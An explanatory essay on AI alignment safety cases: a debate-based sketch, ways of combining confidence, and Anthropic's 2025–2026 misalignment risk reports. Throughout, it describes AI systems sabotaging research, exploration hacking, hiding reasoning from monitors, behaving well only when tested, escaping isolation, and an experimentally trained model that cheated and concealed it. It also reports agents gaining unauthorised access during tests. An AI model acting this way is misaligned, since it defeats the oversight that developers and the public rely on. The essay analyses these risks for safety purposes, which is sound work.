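Buhl, Pfau and two other AISI researchers worked out a trustworthiness argument in detail in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. They call the agent honest if its answers are correct, and they set out to show only that it is honest most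 of the time.

People can't easily check superhuman research, so the company trains the agent through debate. One AI system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability of each. A model that imitates human judges settles a small question at the end, and the result determines the rewards.

The argument starts with the claim that training has taught both debaters to play almost as well as they can, so that neither would gain much by changing its approach. Scores that barely improve with further training are some evidence for this. But a debater might deliberately avoid a winning move so that training never reinforces it, which is called exploration hacking. One possible check is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues call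 it a major gap that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

They next claim that debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, $\varepsilon'$. A complete debate would include every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge at the end of every branch. It would take far too long to run, but they expect its verdicts to be mostly true. A real debate follows a single branch, but if both debaters are strong, the winner should usually be whoever would have won the complete debate, much as one game of Go is evidence about which player is better.

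Debate could go wrong in several ways. The prover might make an argument whose flaw neither side could find in a reasonable time. It might use the same word in different senses in different parts of the argument. The judges might share a bias. In the experiments that Buhl and colleagues review, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this benefit hadn't carried over to cases where the gap was small or absent.

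The argument then has to show that the agent stays honest in use. The company holds debates about all of the agent's answers and actions, and retrains it at regular intervals. This is meant to keep the error rate below $\varepsilon$, a slightly looser limit than $\varepsilon'$.

The last step is to show that the remaining errors can't add up to something unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. They then ask how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage the research, and whether it could take that many in one run. As a made-up example, suppose a run has 2,000 actions and the error rate is one in 1,000, so the average run contains two errors. If errors are independent, the chance that a run contains enough of them for sabotage depends heavily on how many the sabotage requires.

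| Bad actions needed for sabotage | Chance of that many errors in one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |

The same agent is therefore safe enough in one setting and far from safe enough in another, so a graded claim about honesty can support a yes-or-no decision about safety in each setting.

But an agent sabotaging the research wouldn't scatter its errors at random. It could make no errors in four runs and ten in the fifth, which would sabotage a fifth of the research while keeping its average error rate at one in 1,000. The limit on errors therefore has to hold within each run. Buhl and colleagues add a check on the finished paper, which the company uses only if it passes all of several debates. That would catch careless errors, but repeating a debate helps much less if the judges always miss the same kind of error.

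### Settings that can't tolerate errors

Buhl and colleagues use Paul Christiano's definition of "low-stakes". Let $\rho$ be the most harm that a single decision can do and $k$ the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. The setting is low-stakes if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. The cache agent could qualify. If a wrongful deletion wastes half a day of work and the company retrains the agent after every 100 jobs, the agent can waste at most 50 days of work before it is next retrained.

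Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails when an agent could release a dangerous virus or disable the system that monitors it. A single decision could cause serious harm, and retraining the agent afterwards would be too late. They also accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably operate in such settings. Frequent retraining no longer guarantees honesty there either, because a model that has only pretended to be aligned may get the one chance it needs to cause that harm.

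One proposal is to have the agent suggest many possible actions, which are debated before it acts. Its proponents also think that a proof of a low error rate should make people more confident that the system has no terrible goals. That seems reasonable if errors are accidental, but a low error rate is much less reassuring if the agent chooses when to make them.

Even the research agent's setting is low-stakes only if the data centre is secure and the runs are separate. Buhl and colleagues analyse the risk of false papers but leave the cases against escape and malicious code to others. A single escape might cause a disaster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated although they were supposed to be isolated, so a company would need strong evidence of isolation before relying on it.

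Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". They hope that careful use of early systems for alignment research will count as low-stakes, and that this research will help make later systems safe.

### How doubt adds up

The debate argument fails if any one of its four main claims is false. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The developer should be only $0.9^4$, or 66%, sure of all four. Longer arguments do worse. For ten independent claims, each held with 95% confidence,

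$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so there is a 40% chance that at least one is false. If the claims aren't independent, confidence in all ten could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if they are all true or false together, and 50% if no two of them can be false at once.

Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a company would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. The company would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise its safety case and one to switch off the model. With illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps, confidence in the whole claim was 22%. To reach 95%, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the argument's seven components.

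A similar problem in philosophy is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so for any given ticket, it seems reasonable to believe that it will lose. But if you believe this of every ticket, you seem committed to believing that they will all lose, which you know is false.

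The paradox arises from two rules that look harmless separately: believe whatever is probable enough, and believe whatever follows from your beliefs. People who write safety cases often follow both. They accept a claim once the evidence for it is strong enough, then treat it as true in the rest of the argument. If the standard is 95%, a conclusion that rests on ten accepted claims can have about a 40% chance of being wrong, even if no step contains a mistake.

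One way to avoid this problem is to drop the second rule and keep track of the probabilities. Another is to set a much stricter standard for believing anything.

### A firm conclusion or a number?

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the stricter standard in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024). They want safety cases built with their method, Assurance 2.0, to reach a firm conclusion. Each step should follow logically from the ones below it, and the whole argument should be "indefeasible", meaning that its makers have looked for objections so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier manifesto for the method, asks developers to search actively for such objections, called defeaters, and record how they answered them. Small doubts may remain if the developer can show that they don't matter even when added together.

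Searching for defeaters can reveal mistakes that no calculation would. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found the system might launch by accident. They recommend reviewers from outside the AI company for the same reason.

Bloomfield and Rushby distrust numbers as a test of whether an argument is sound. If an argument rests on ten claims, each held at 95% confidence, multiplying them gives 60% confidence in the whole. Deleting one claim raises that to 63%, even if the claim was essential. They cite Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods of calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results.

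Other safety engineers are also sceptical of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) viewed them negatively and only one viewed them positively. The same study describes an alternative, which is to count how many known objections a developer has answered. But the count doesn't show how serious the unanswered objections are, so a case that scores 18 out of 20 could have two trivial gaps or two fatal ones.

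Barrett and colleagues want a numerical estimate of confidence in the safety case because someone deciding on a release needs to know how much to trust it. But they use Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 and agree that such figures are hard to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby also see a use for numbers, mainly in comparing arguments. The two groups therefore disagree less about method than about how much to rely on a final percentage.

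*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) bases the calculation on how the claims support the conclusion. Multiplying the confidences is still right when every step depends on the one before it, as in the example of taking a model offline. If two independent lines of evidence support the same conclusion, we multiply the doubts instead. For example, if testing leaves a 5% doubt and a separate analysis of the code leaves 10%, the combined doubt is 0.5%.

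A developer could combine the debate argument with another argument, perhaps one based on the model's internal activity. If each gave 66% confidence on its own and they failed independently, the two together would give about 88%. Buhl and colleagues hope that several flawed arguments could make a decent case. But the arguments might not fail independently, because a model capable of deceiving its judges might also be good at hiding from tools that examine its internals.

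When claims cover separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby take a weighted average of the confidence in each claim. In their example, confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5%. This average is sensible if the system will face only one of the three hazards, with probabilities equal to the weights. It would be misleading for a system that will face all three, because confidence that it handles every one can't exceed 80%. A model in wide use will eventually meet nearly every situation, so a developer who claims that it never misbehaves shouldn't average confidence this way.

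Both numerical and verbal estimates can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious worries about its seals in cold weather. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant.

The best choice depends partly on the top claim. A firm conclusion suits a claim about a trait, such as "the agent can't spend more than £50", if the developer can prove it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that when a failure rate matters, it should be part of the claim itself. A claim about expected harm also has to include the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that a model's misbehaviour rate is at most one in 10,000, but that the rate would be 1% if the argument failed. The expected rate could then be

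$$0.95\times0.0001+0.05\times0.01\approx0.0006$$

which is six times the limit in the claim. Most of the expected harm comes from the 5% chance that the safety case is mistaken, and a firm conclusion that left this out would make the model look much safer than it is.

### Too late and too little?

Feakins and colleagues object that so many of alignment researchers' safety cases start from a finished model. They also think the cases cover too few harms. Clymer and colleagues, for example, count a harm as catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage. Flattery by a model could harm many people psychologically and still fall far below that threshold. They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of training, since a decision at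 one stage affects the risks at the next.

Their own example starts with the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It considers two hazardous events: the model helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears aligned while hiding different goals. For each event, the argument divides the controls into those used during development, at deployment and afterwards, and gives evidence for each group.

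For deceptive alignment, the developer would have to show what it did during training to make hidden goals less likely, what it did to control the remaining risk at release, and how it would watch for signs of deception until it withdrew the model. If monitoring revealed deception, the developer would have to revisit the earlier parts of the argument. A case built this way is clearly better than one that consists only of test results from the week before release.

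Alignment researchers can fairly reply that the example organizes the evidence better but doesn't make it much stronger. It draws partly on the debate-based sketch, which Buhl and colleagues themselves don't consider strong yet. Aircraft engineers can point to design decisions because they understand how those decisions prevent crashes. Nobody understands deceptive alignment that well, so a complete record of training decisions could still leave a developer unsure whether any of them worked. Addressing the two hazardous events doesn't establish the top goal either. Feakins and colleagues say they chose two out of many, and a full case would need to cover the rest.

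The criticism of lateness fits some alignment work better than other work. The debate-based sketch relies mainly on how the developer trains the model, and the developer continues that training while the model is in use. The sketch's narrow scope is also defensible if the developer covers other harms elsewhere. A case about sabotage doesn't need to address flattery, as long as nobody treats it as a case for the safety of the whole product.

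The criticism is strongest for decisions that later tests can't make up for. Feakins and colleagues suggest that managers should weigh the risks of a new design before building it, such as one that performs better but makes a model's reasoning harder to read. A developer who chooses that design loses some of the best evidence about deception, and even a perfect set of tests before release wouldn't replace it.

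## Anthropic's misalignment risk reports as a worked case

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published a series of reports on the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting in misaligned ways. Its overall risk rating rose only from "very low" to "low", but the argument behind the rating changed much more. The early reports relied heavily on the claim that the models had no dangerous goals. In August 2026, Anthropic instead added up the expected harm from several kinds of misalignment, some of which it knew to exist.

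In its April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the threat as a model that has wide access inside a powerful organisation and tampers with its systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The worst harm would come later, from more powerful AI systems that the tampering had made more dangerous. Anthropic concentrates on tampering that would make such harm much more likely, such as a 50% proportional increase in the chance of a global catastrophe, which would raise a 2% chance to 3%. Nobody could observe that change directly, so the reports have to depend more on argument than on a record of accidents.

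### The claim about goals

Bowman and colleagues released the pilot report on 28 October 2025, together with an internal review and one by METR. They had finished the main draft on 20 August, and most of the evidence dates from before then (Anthropic, 2025). They had only moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 lacked coherent dangerous goals. That confidence alone could not justify rating the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", so the rating also had to depend on what the model could do and what would stop it.

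METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It mainly disagreed about "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which Opus 4 might in theory do often without the report's tests making it obvious. This is a weakness in any claim about coherent goals, because a model could act badly out of something more like habit, without a plan that anyone could find. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited. METR was in a good position to judge, because it had read the unredacted report, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees.

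In February 2026, Anthropic prepared a Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 to comply with its safety policy. A broader Risk Report that month denied that Anthropic's models had dangerous coherent goals but admitted "limited context-dependent misalignment". This was more candid than a claim about goals alone, but a reader who accepts both statements still needs a way to combine them into a single rating.

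METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried that Anthropic's alignment tests might miss misaligned behaviour because the model could recognise that it was being tested. The tests had already missed some minor cases, which suggested that there might be others. METR also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

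An incident involving this model had already happened, although nobody knew it yet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a test in January. Anthropic found the record only in August. METR's statement was accurate because the break-in did not happen in public use. But a lack of known incidents is only as reassuring as the search for them is thorough, and the search had missed this serious case for seven months.

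### Better behaviour and higher risk

The April update seems to give good news about Mythos Preview's behaviour and bad news about its risk. Anthropic gave no single average misbehaviour rate for the model, so the claim that behaviour had improved depends on the company's judgement that this was its best-aligned model so far. The model would still sometimes take concerning actions to get past an obstacle, and earlier versions had in rare cases actively hidden what they were doing.

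Anthropic assessed separately how likely the model was to attempt a harmful action and how likely an attempt was to succeed. As an invented example, suppose an older model attempts a seriously harmful act in two of every million tasks, and 1% of its attempts succeed. A newer model makes such an attempt in one of every million tasks, but 3% of its attempts succeed and staff give it twice as many tasks. The newer model attempts harm half as often per task, but does three times as much harm in total.

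How a model is used also affects the risk. Anthropic considered the threat very unlikely for models that couldn't reliably do complex technical work and whose work people always checked. It thought the danger would be higher if models did the work of senior engineers with very little oversight. Mythos Preview was already working extensively as an autonomous agent, and could have taken most of the harmful actions Anthropic assessed.

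The assessed risk can also rise because evaluators know less about a new model. One of Anthropic's arguments was that previous models had shown no sign of dangerous goals in use, so a similar new model probably had none either. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between earlier releases. Anthropic had also tried to create misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. But those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, so they were weaker evidence about it.

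A developer could therefore see less misbehaviour in every test and still be right to think a hidden fault is more likely, because experience with earlier models becomes less relevant with each large jump in capability.

Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these were a significant danger at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but it acknowledged that the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models. In the first version of the update, Anthropic wrote that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. In a revised version, it claimed only an achievable path to "significant improvement", at least on the alignment failures it had identified in Mythos Preview. The revised claim is weaker because it doesn't cover unidentified failures, and the improvement could be significant without being enough to keep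 risks low.

Anthropic assessed separately whether the model would attempt sabotage and whether it would succeed, but it used tests of whether the model could hide its behaviour as evidence on both questions, so one mistake in those tests would affect both answers. Suppose the model has a one in 1,000 chance of attempting sabotage, and an average model would succeed one time in 100. Multiplying these gives a one in 100,000 chance of successful sabotage. But if the models that attempt sabotage are mostly the ones that are good at hiding, they might succeed half the time, which would make the chance one in 2,000.

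### The August decomposition

The August 2026 report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, as they stood on 15 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily and found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic had called the threat "sabotage" in February, but now called it "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which covers harm whether or not a model intended it.

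Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe. A model might quietly do poor work on safety research in general, or undermine particular pieces of it. It might plant flaws in code to help later misaligned models, or poison the data used to train them. It might copy itself to outside computers, or run inside Anthropic without authorisation. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments, two routes that the April update did not list.

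From the total expected harm that it defines as risk, Anthropic first sets aside harm by routes that aren't on its list, and harm from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose. It argues separately that both are low. It then divides the remaining risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive, and unknown misalignment that is severe and context-dependent. "Severe" means that it could contribute to one of the eight routes. The risk from the three parts is

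$$R = P_1H_1U_1 + P_2H_2U_2 + P_3H_3U_3$$

where $P$ is the chance that this kind of misalignment occurs, $H$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. Anthropic rates the factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs ($P$) | Expected harm if it does ($H$) | Share not stopped ($U$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
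| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, for chance and harm together | Included in the previous column | Low |

The last column restates Anthropic's wording. For example, Anthropic considers harm from unknown pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so the column gives the share of harm that is not mitigated as somewhat low.

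The first row treats misalignment as graded. Anthropic has already seen these models misbehave, so there is little doubt that known misalignment occurs, and the question is how much harm it does. The second row is mostly binary. The model either has a severe fault that affects a broad range of its work or it doesn't, and $P$ measures the doubt about which is true, as with the doubtful system that fails in every episode or in none. The third row mixes the two notions. A model either has a dangerous response to some unusual situation or it doesn't, but the harm depends on how often the situation comes up.

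Mowshowitz agrees that the formula is correct but calls it an accounting identity. He doubts that it is a useful way to think about the problem, because nobody knows how to measure its terms. Writing a risk as a product doesn't provide any of the numbers, but it does put a possible hidden fault and an observed amount of misbehaviour on the same scale, which solves the problem that the February report left open. It also lets critics say exactly which factor they think is wrong, as Mowshowitz does.

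### The reasons for each rating

Anthropic rates the harm from known misalignment as low because the models' bad behaviour seemed to come from trying too hard to complete their tasks, and it had seen no evidence that they were secretly working towards something else. But deliberately poor work is hard to detect, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests when it published the report. Those transcripts were among the most relevant evidence available, so the rating was more provisional than the word "known" suggests.

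Anthropic concludes that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, each of which it says supports a weaker claim. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment. It judges it only "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and on an examination of how it trained the models being assessed. Anthropic also reported that it had become less confident in the evidence from deliberately misaligned models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

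Several weaker pieces of evidence can reasonably support a strong conclusion, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. Some of this evidence is probably good. For example, Anthropic looks for training tasks that would reward a model for seeking power, and reported in April that none had scored highly. But Mowshowitz points out that the check assumes the model will do each task in the intended way. A task that is broken or too hard may reward a shortcut that nobody considered when judging it harmless.

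The evidence about context-dependent misalignment is similar but weaker, because a fault that appears only in rare situations is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to turn such a fault into a catastrophe, and that current models probably can't. In April, Anthropic had said it worried most about a situation that triggers a rare bad action and also happens to be a good opportunity to do serious damage. It expected this combination to be rare, but possible. It may be less rare if the opportunity itself is the trigger.

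Anthropic's main argument that its safeguards would stop reversible harm is that a model would need several attempts. Automated monitoring covers much of the models' internal work, though not all of it, and people review the most worrying cases. At least one attempt would therefore probably attract attention, and Anthropic could then respond. If each attempt had a 30% chance of detection, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have a

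$$1-0.7^{10}\approx97\%$$

chance of leading to at least one detection. The argument is much weaker if one attempt is enough, because the chance is then only 30%. It fails completely for a model that can tell when nobody is watching and acts only at those times.

Mowshowitz doubts the argument on other grounds. Anthropic already notices some misbehaviour and tolerates it, so an early attempt at sabotage might not stand out. Anthropic also failed to notice that its models had reached the real internet in many of its tests until events at OpenAI led it to check. That failure was in tests, not in the internal work that the monitoring covers, but it suggests that Anthropic should be careful about assuming it would notice sabotage.

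For irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, Anthropic argues that it would probably detect the attempt and limit the damage. Mowshowitz isn't convinced, and sees no reason to assume that the consequences of an escape by Model 2 would be mild. His objection seems strong, because a reversible act can still be corrected if it is detected after the first attempt, but there may be very little anyone can do once a model has escaped.

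### If the models could hide

Anthropic's first claim in the August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are abilities to deliberately undermine the methods people use to oversee a model, for example by planning without writing the plan down or by acting so selectively that nobody sees a pattern. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without showing it, keeping things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions.

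Several factors in the formula depend on this claim, though it isn't a factor itself. Most of the other arguments have the same form: severe misalignment would produce signs, and there aren't any. If a model could hide those signs, their absence would be very weak evidence against severe misalignment.

In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, passing the test lowered the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1% if a misaligned model would usually fail, but left it at 10% if a misaligned model would always pass. A model that could hide its misalignment would also be more likely to evade the monitoring. Underestimating a model's covert capabilities could therefore make two of the three factors in the second row too low.

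Anthropic recognises this, and the first limitation it lists in its assessment is that a model may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about these capabilities were wrong. The evidence for that claim is also partly circular, because a model that is good at concealment might deliberately do badly when tested for it. This is less of a worry for models that clearly struggle with simpler forms of concealment, and Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now.

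Evaluation awareness raises a similar problem. Anthropic argues that it only partly undermines the alignment assessment, but Mowshowitz replies that it would do so much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. That is the relevant case, since the assessment is meant to detect such a model. A harmless model that recognises a test has no reason to change its behaviour, so the average effect of evaluation awareness across mostly harmless models could badly understate its effect on a dangerous one.

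$U_2$ is the share of harm that would get past mitigations if the model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had found. In that situation, the training checks, the alignment assessment and the early monitoring would already have failed. Mowshowitz therefore thinks mitigation is unlikely, while Anthropic calls it "somewhat likely". His argument is persuasive for safeguards that depend on noticing bad intentions, but less so for simple limits on access, which can work even when everyone trusts the model.

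### The formula with numbers

Anthropic published no figures for these factors. The numbers in this table are purely illustrative, and measure harm in expected catastrophes a year.

| Kind of misalignment | $P$ | $H$ | $U$ | Expected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
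| Total | | | | 0.00055 |

The total risk is about one catastrophe in 1,800 years. Pervasive misalignment contributes 73% of it, although it has only a 1% chance of existing. Known misalignment is certain to occur, but with these numbers, eliminating every kind of misbehaviour the company had ever observed would reduce the total by only 9%.

The result also depends heavily on $H_2$, the factor that Anthropic left unrated. If $H_2$ were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the total would be about four times as high. Anthropic understandably didn't try to rate it, since that would mean imagining how much damage a broadly misaligned model would do after fooling everyone. But without that factor, a low rating for the chance of pervasive misalignment isn't enough to show that the risk from it is small.

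Now suppose that the claim about covert capabilities is wrong. $P_2$ goes back up to 0.1, and safeguards stop only a tenth of the harm from either kind of unknown misalignment. The total rises to about 0.01, or one catastrophe a century, which is 18 times higher. If there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong, the expected total is

$$0.9\times0.00055+0.1\times0.00995\approx0.0015$$

About two thirds of this comes from the 10% chance that the models can hide, so better evidence about covert capabilities would be more useful than a more exact measurement of misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about.

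### From "very low" to "low"

SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain of them. This reasoning differs slightly from SiliconANGLE's explanation, which attributes the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

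Incidents can reasonably have this effect even if none of them came close to a catastrophe. The misalignment section doesn't directly cover ordinary hacking, so a break-in during a test adds little to the expected harm. But Anthropic's tests before the summer gave no sign that the break-ins would happen. That is a reason to doubt those tests, and the claims about severe misalignment are based on the same kind of test.

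Mowshowitz disputes that "very low" was still defensible. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. So if "low" means a higher range of risk than "very low", the total must be at least "low", however strong the arguments about natural misalignment are. Mowshowitz is inclined to call it "medium".

A disagreement like this is hard to settle because Anthropic doesn't define the words. A reader could take "low" to mean one in 100 or one in 100,000. The uncertainty grows when the words describe factors that are multiplied together. If two people agree that the chance, the harm and the unstopped share are all "low", but one person's number for each is ten times the other's, their risk estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

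A small correction to an earlier document shows the same problem. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic changed the description of alignment risk in the summary of Mythos 5's system card, the document released with the model, from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The mismatch was probably just a drafting mistake, but someone who had only the evidence, and not the later section, could not have worked out which word was correct.

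Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests show more than that training taught the models to do well on them. The August report is more structured than her complaint suggests, since it sets out eight numbered claims and how they fit together. But she is right that nobody could check a claim such as "expected harm is low" without knowing how much harm would make it false.

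### When the context is "not in a test"

Mowshowitz identified a flaw in the division between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. The context that triggers misalignment could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or its having enough power to gain a lot from misbehaving. Both situations would be rare in tests but could become common as companies give models more real work.

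This matters for the sum because the third row has a much lower $H$ than the second. If a quarter of the illustrative table's 20% chance of context-dependent misalignment is really a chance that the model misbehaves broadly whenever it thinks it is unobserved, the expected harm for that quarter should be 0.1, as for pervasive misalignment, instead of 0.005. Even if safeguards still stopped 90% of the harm, the total would nearly double, to about 0.001.

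An experiment in the August report shows that training can produce this kind of dependence. According to Mowshowitz, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores. When they gave it impossible coding tasks, it often cheated. When they presented the same setup as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and often reasoned that the test called for honest behaviour. Before the training, presenting the setup as a test made no significant difference to how much the model cheated. When the trained model was told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done.

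In other situations, where no score or grader was involved, the model seemed fairly well aligned. An assessment that used only such situations would have missed the problem, and an obvious test for cheating would have underestimated it. The researchers had trained the model to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show that Mythos 5 or Model 2 does the same. But it is a good reason not to assume that context-dependent misalignment occurs only in unimportant parts of a model's work.

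Anthropic partly accepts these objections. Besides covert capabilities, it lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz thinks they will, at least in some cases. A model clever enough to see that sabotage would fail has a reason not to try, so it might behave well for some time after becoming capable of sabotage, then change once success looked likely. He complains that Anthropic makes such concessions without adjusting its conclusions. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic chose "low" due to increased uncertainty, but the individual ratings in the formula do not seem to reflect these concessions.

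He also disputes that the list of eight routes is sufficient. Anthropic wrote the list itself, so its success in dealing with those eight is little evidence of safety from dangers it didn't think of. A list like this can miss cases such as the Hugging Face attack, where the agents damaged OpenAI's tests and training mostly as a side effect of trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than through a plan to undermine safety research. An infusion pump's makers can add allergic reactions to their list after seeing them with earlier pumps, but there are no earlier superhuman models to learn from.

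### METR's October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

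This review was relatively light. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas for the pilot METR could also question employees. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. Praise in a review that Anthropic could have blocked would be weak evidence, but the criticisms are more convincing because Anthropic allowed their publication.

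*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR as questioning the methodology while affirming that risk is low. Both positions can be right, since a bad argument can have a correct conclusion. But how long the risk stays low depends on why it is low. If the reason is that a model is well aligned, a more capable model with the same goals might still be safe. If the reason is that the model isn't skilled enough to do catastrophic harm, the safety case is an argument from inability, and each increase in skill weakens it. In the formula, limited capability keeps $H$ small and supports the claim that models can't hide misalignment. It supports a small $P$ only by making the tests for misalignment harder to fool.

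METR's doubt about the method also affects how much anyone should learn from the next rating. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk from a later model is high. Suppose too that the method would still give a rating of "low" in 80% of such cases, and would always give it when the risk really was low. After another "low" rating, the chance that the risk is high would be

$$\frac{0.2\times0.8}{0.2\times0.8+0.8}\approx17\%$$

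so the whole exercise would have reduced it by only three percentage points.

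## Deciding whether and how widely to deploy

A company that has rated a model's risk still has to decide whether to release it, and that decision is yes or no even if alignment is a matter of degree. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that nobody can reduce AI's risks "to precisely zero". A company that releases a model therefore accepts some chance of harm for the sake of some benefit.

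### Weighing benefit against harm

The simplest rule is to release a model if its expected benefit is larger than its expected harm:

$$B > p \times N \times s$$

Here $B$ is the benefit, $p$ the rate of failures that the safeguards don't stop, $N$ the exposure and $s$ the average harm from a failure. Anthropic has adopted something like this in words. In its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it commits to explaining in each risk report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

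Suppose each clean-up job by the build-cache agent saves £2 of somebody's time, and one job in 20,000 wrongly deletes something, which costs £200. The table compares use inside one company with use by all the customers of a large cloud provider.

| | One company | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs a year | 200,000 | 200 million |
| Benefit | £400,000 | £400 million |
| Wrongful deletions | 10 | 10,000 |
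| Harm at £200 each | £2,000 | £2 million |
| Harm if one deletion in 1,000 costs £50 million | Does not apply | £502 million |

If the agent is used a thousand times as much, the benefit and the harm both grow a thousandfold, so the rule gives the same answer. Scale changes the answer only if it changes the benefit of each job or the harm from each failure, which it often does. For example, a cloud provider stores some files that thousands of companies rely on. The last row shows that if the agent occasionally deletes one of those files, the harm is larger than the benefit, although the agent behaves exactly as it did before. The benefit of each job may also fall, because people tend to use a new tool first where it helps most.

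### When the sum misleads

The rule works badly when harm is irreversible. Suppose each new model makes the world 2% better off but has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves nothing. The expected result of one release is $0.99\times1.02\approx1.01$, a gain, so the company should release the model and, by the same reasoning, each one after it. After 100 releases the expected value is about 2.65 times the starting value, but there is a 63% chance that nothing is left. The average is high only because the world is about seven times as well off in the other 37% of cases. Someone who believes firmly in expected value might accept this, but most of the people who had to live through it probably wouldn't.

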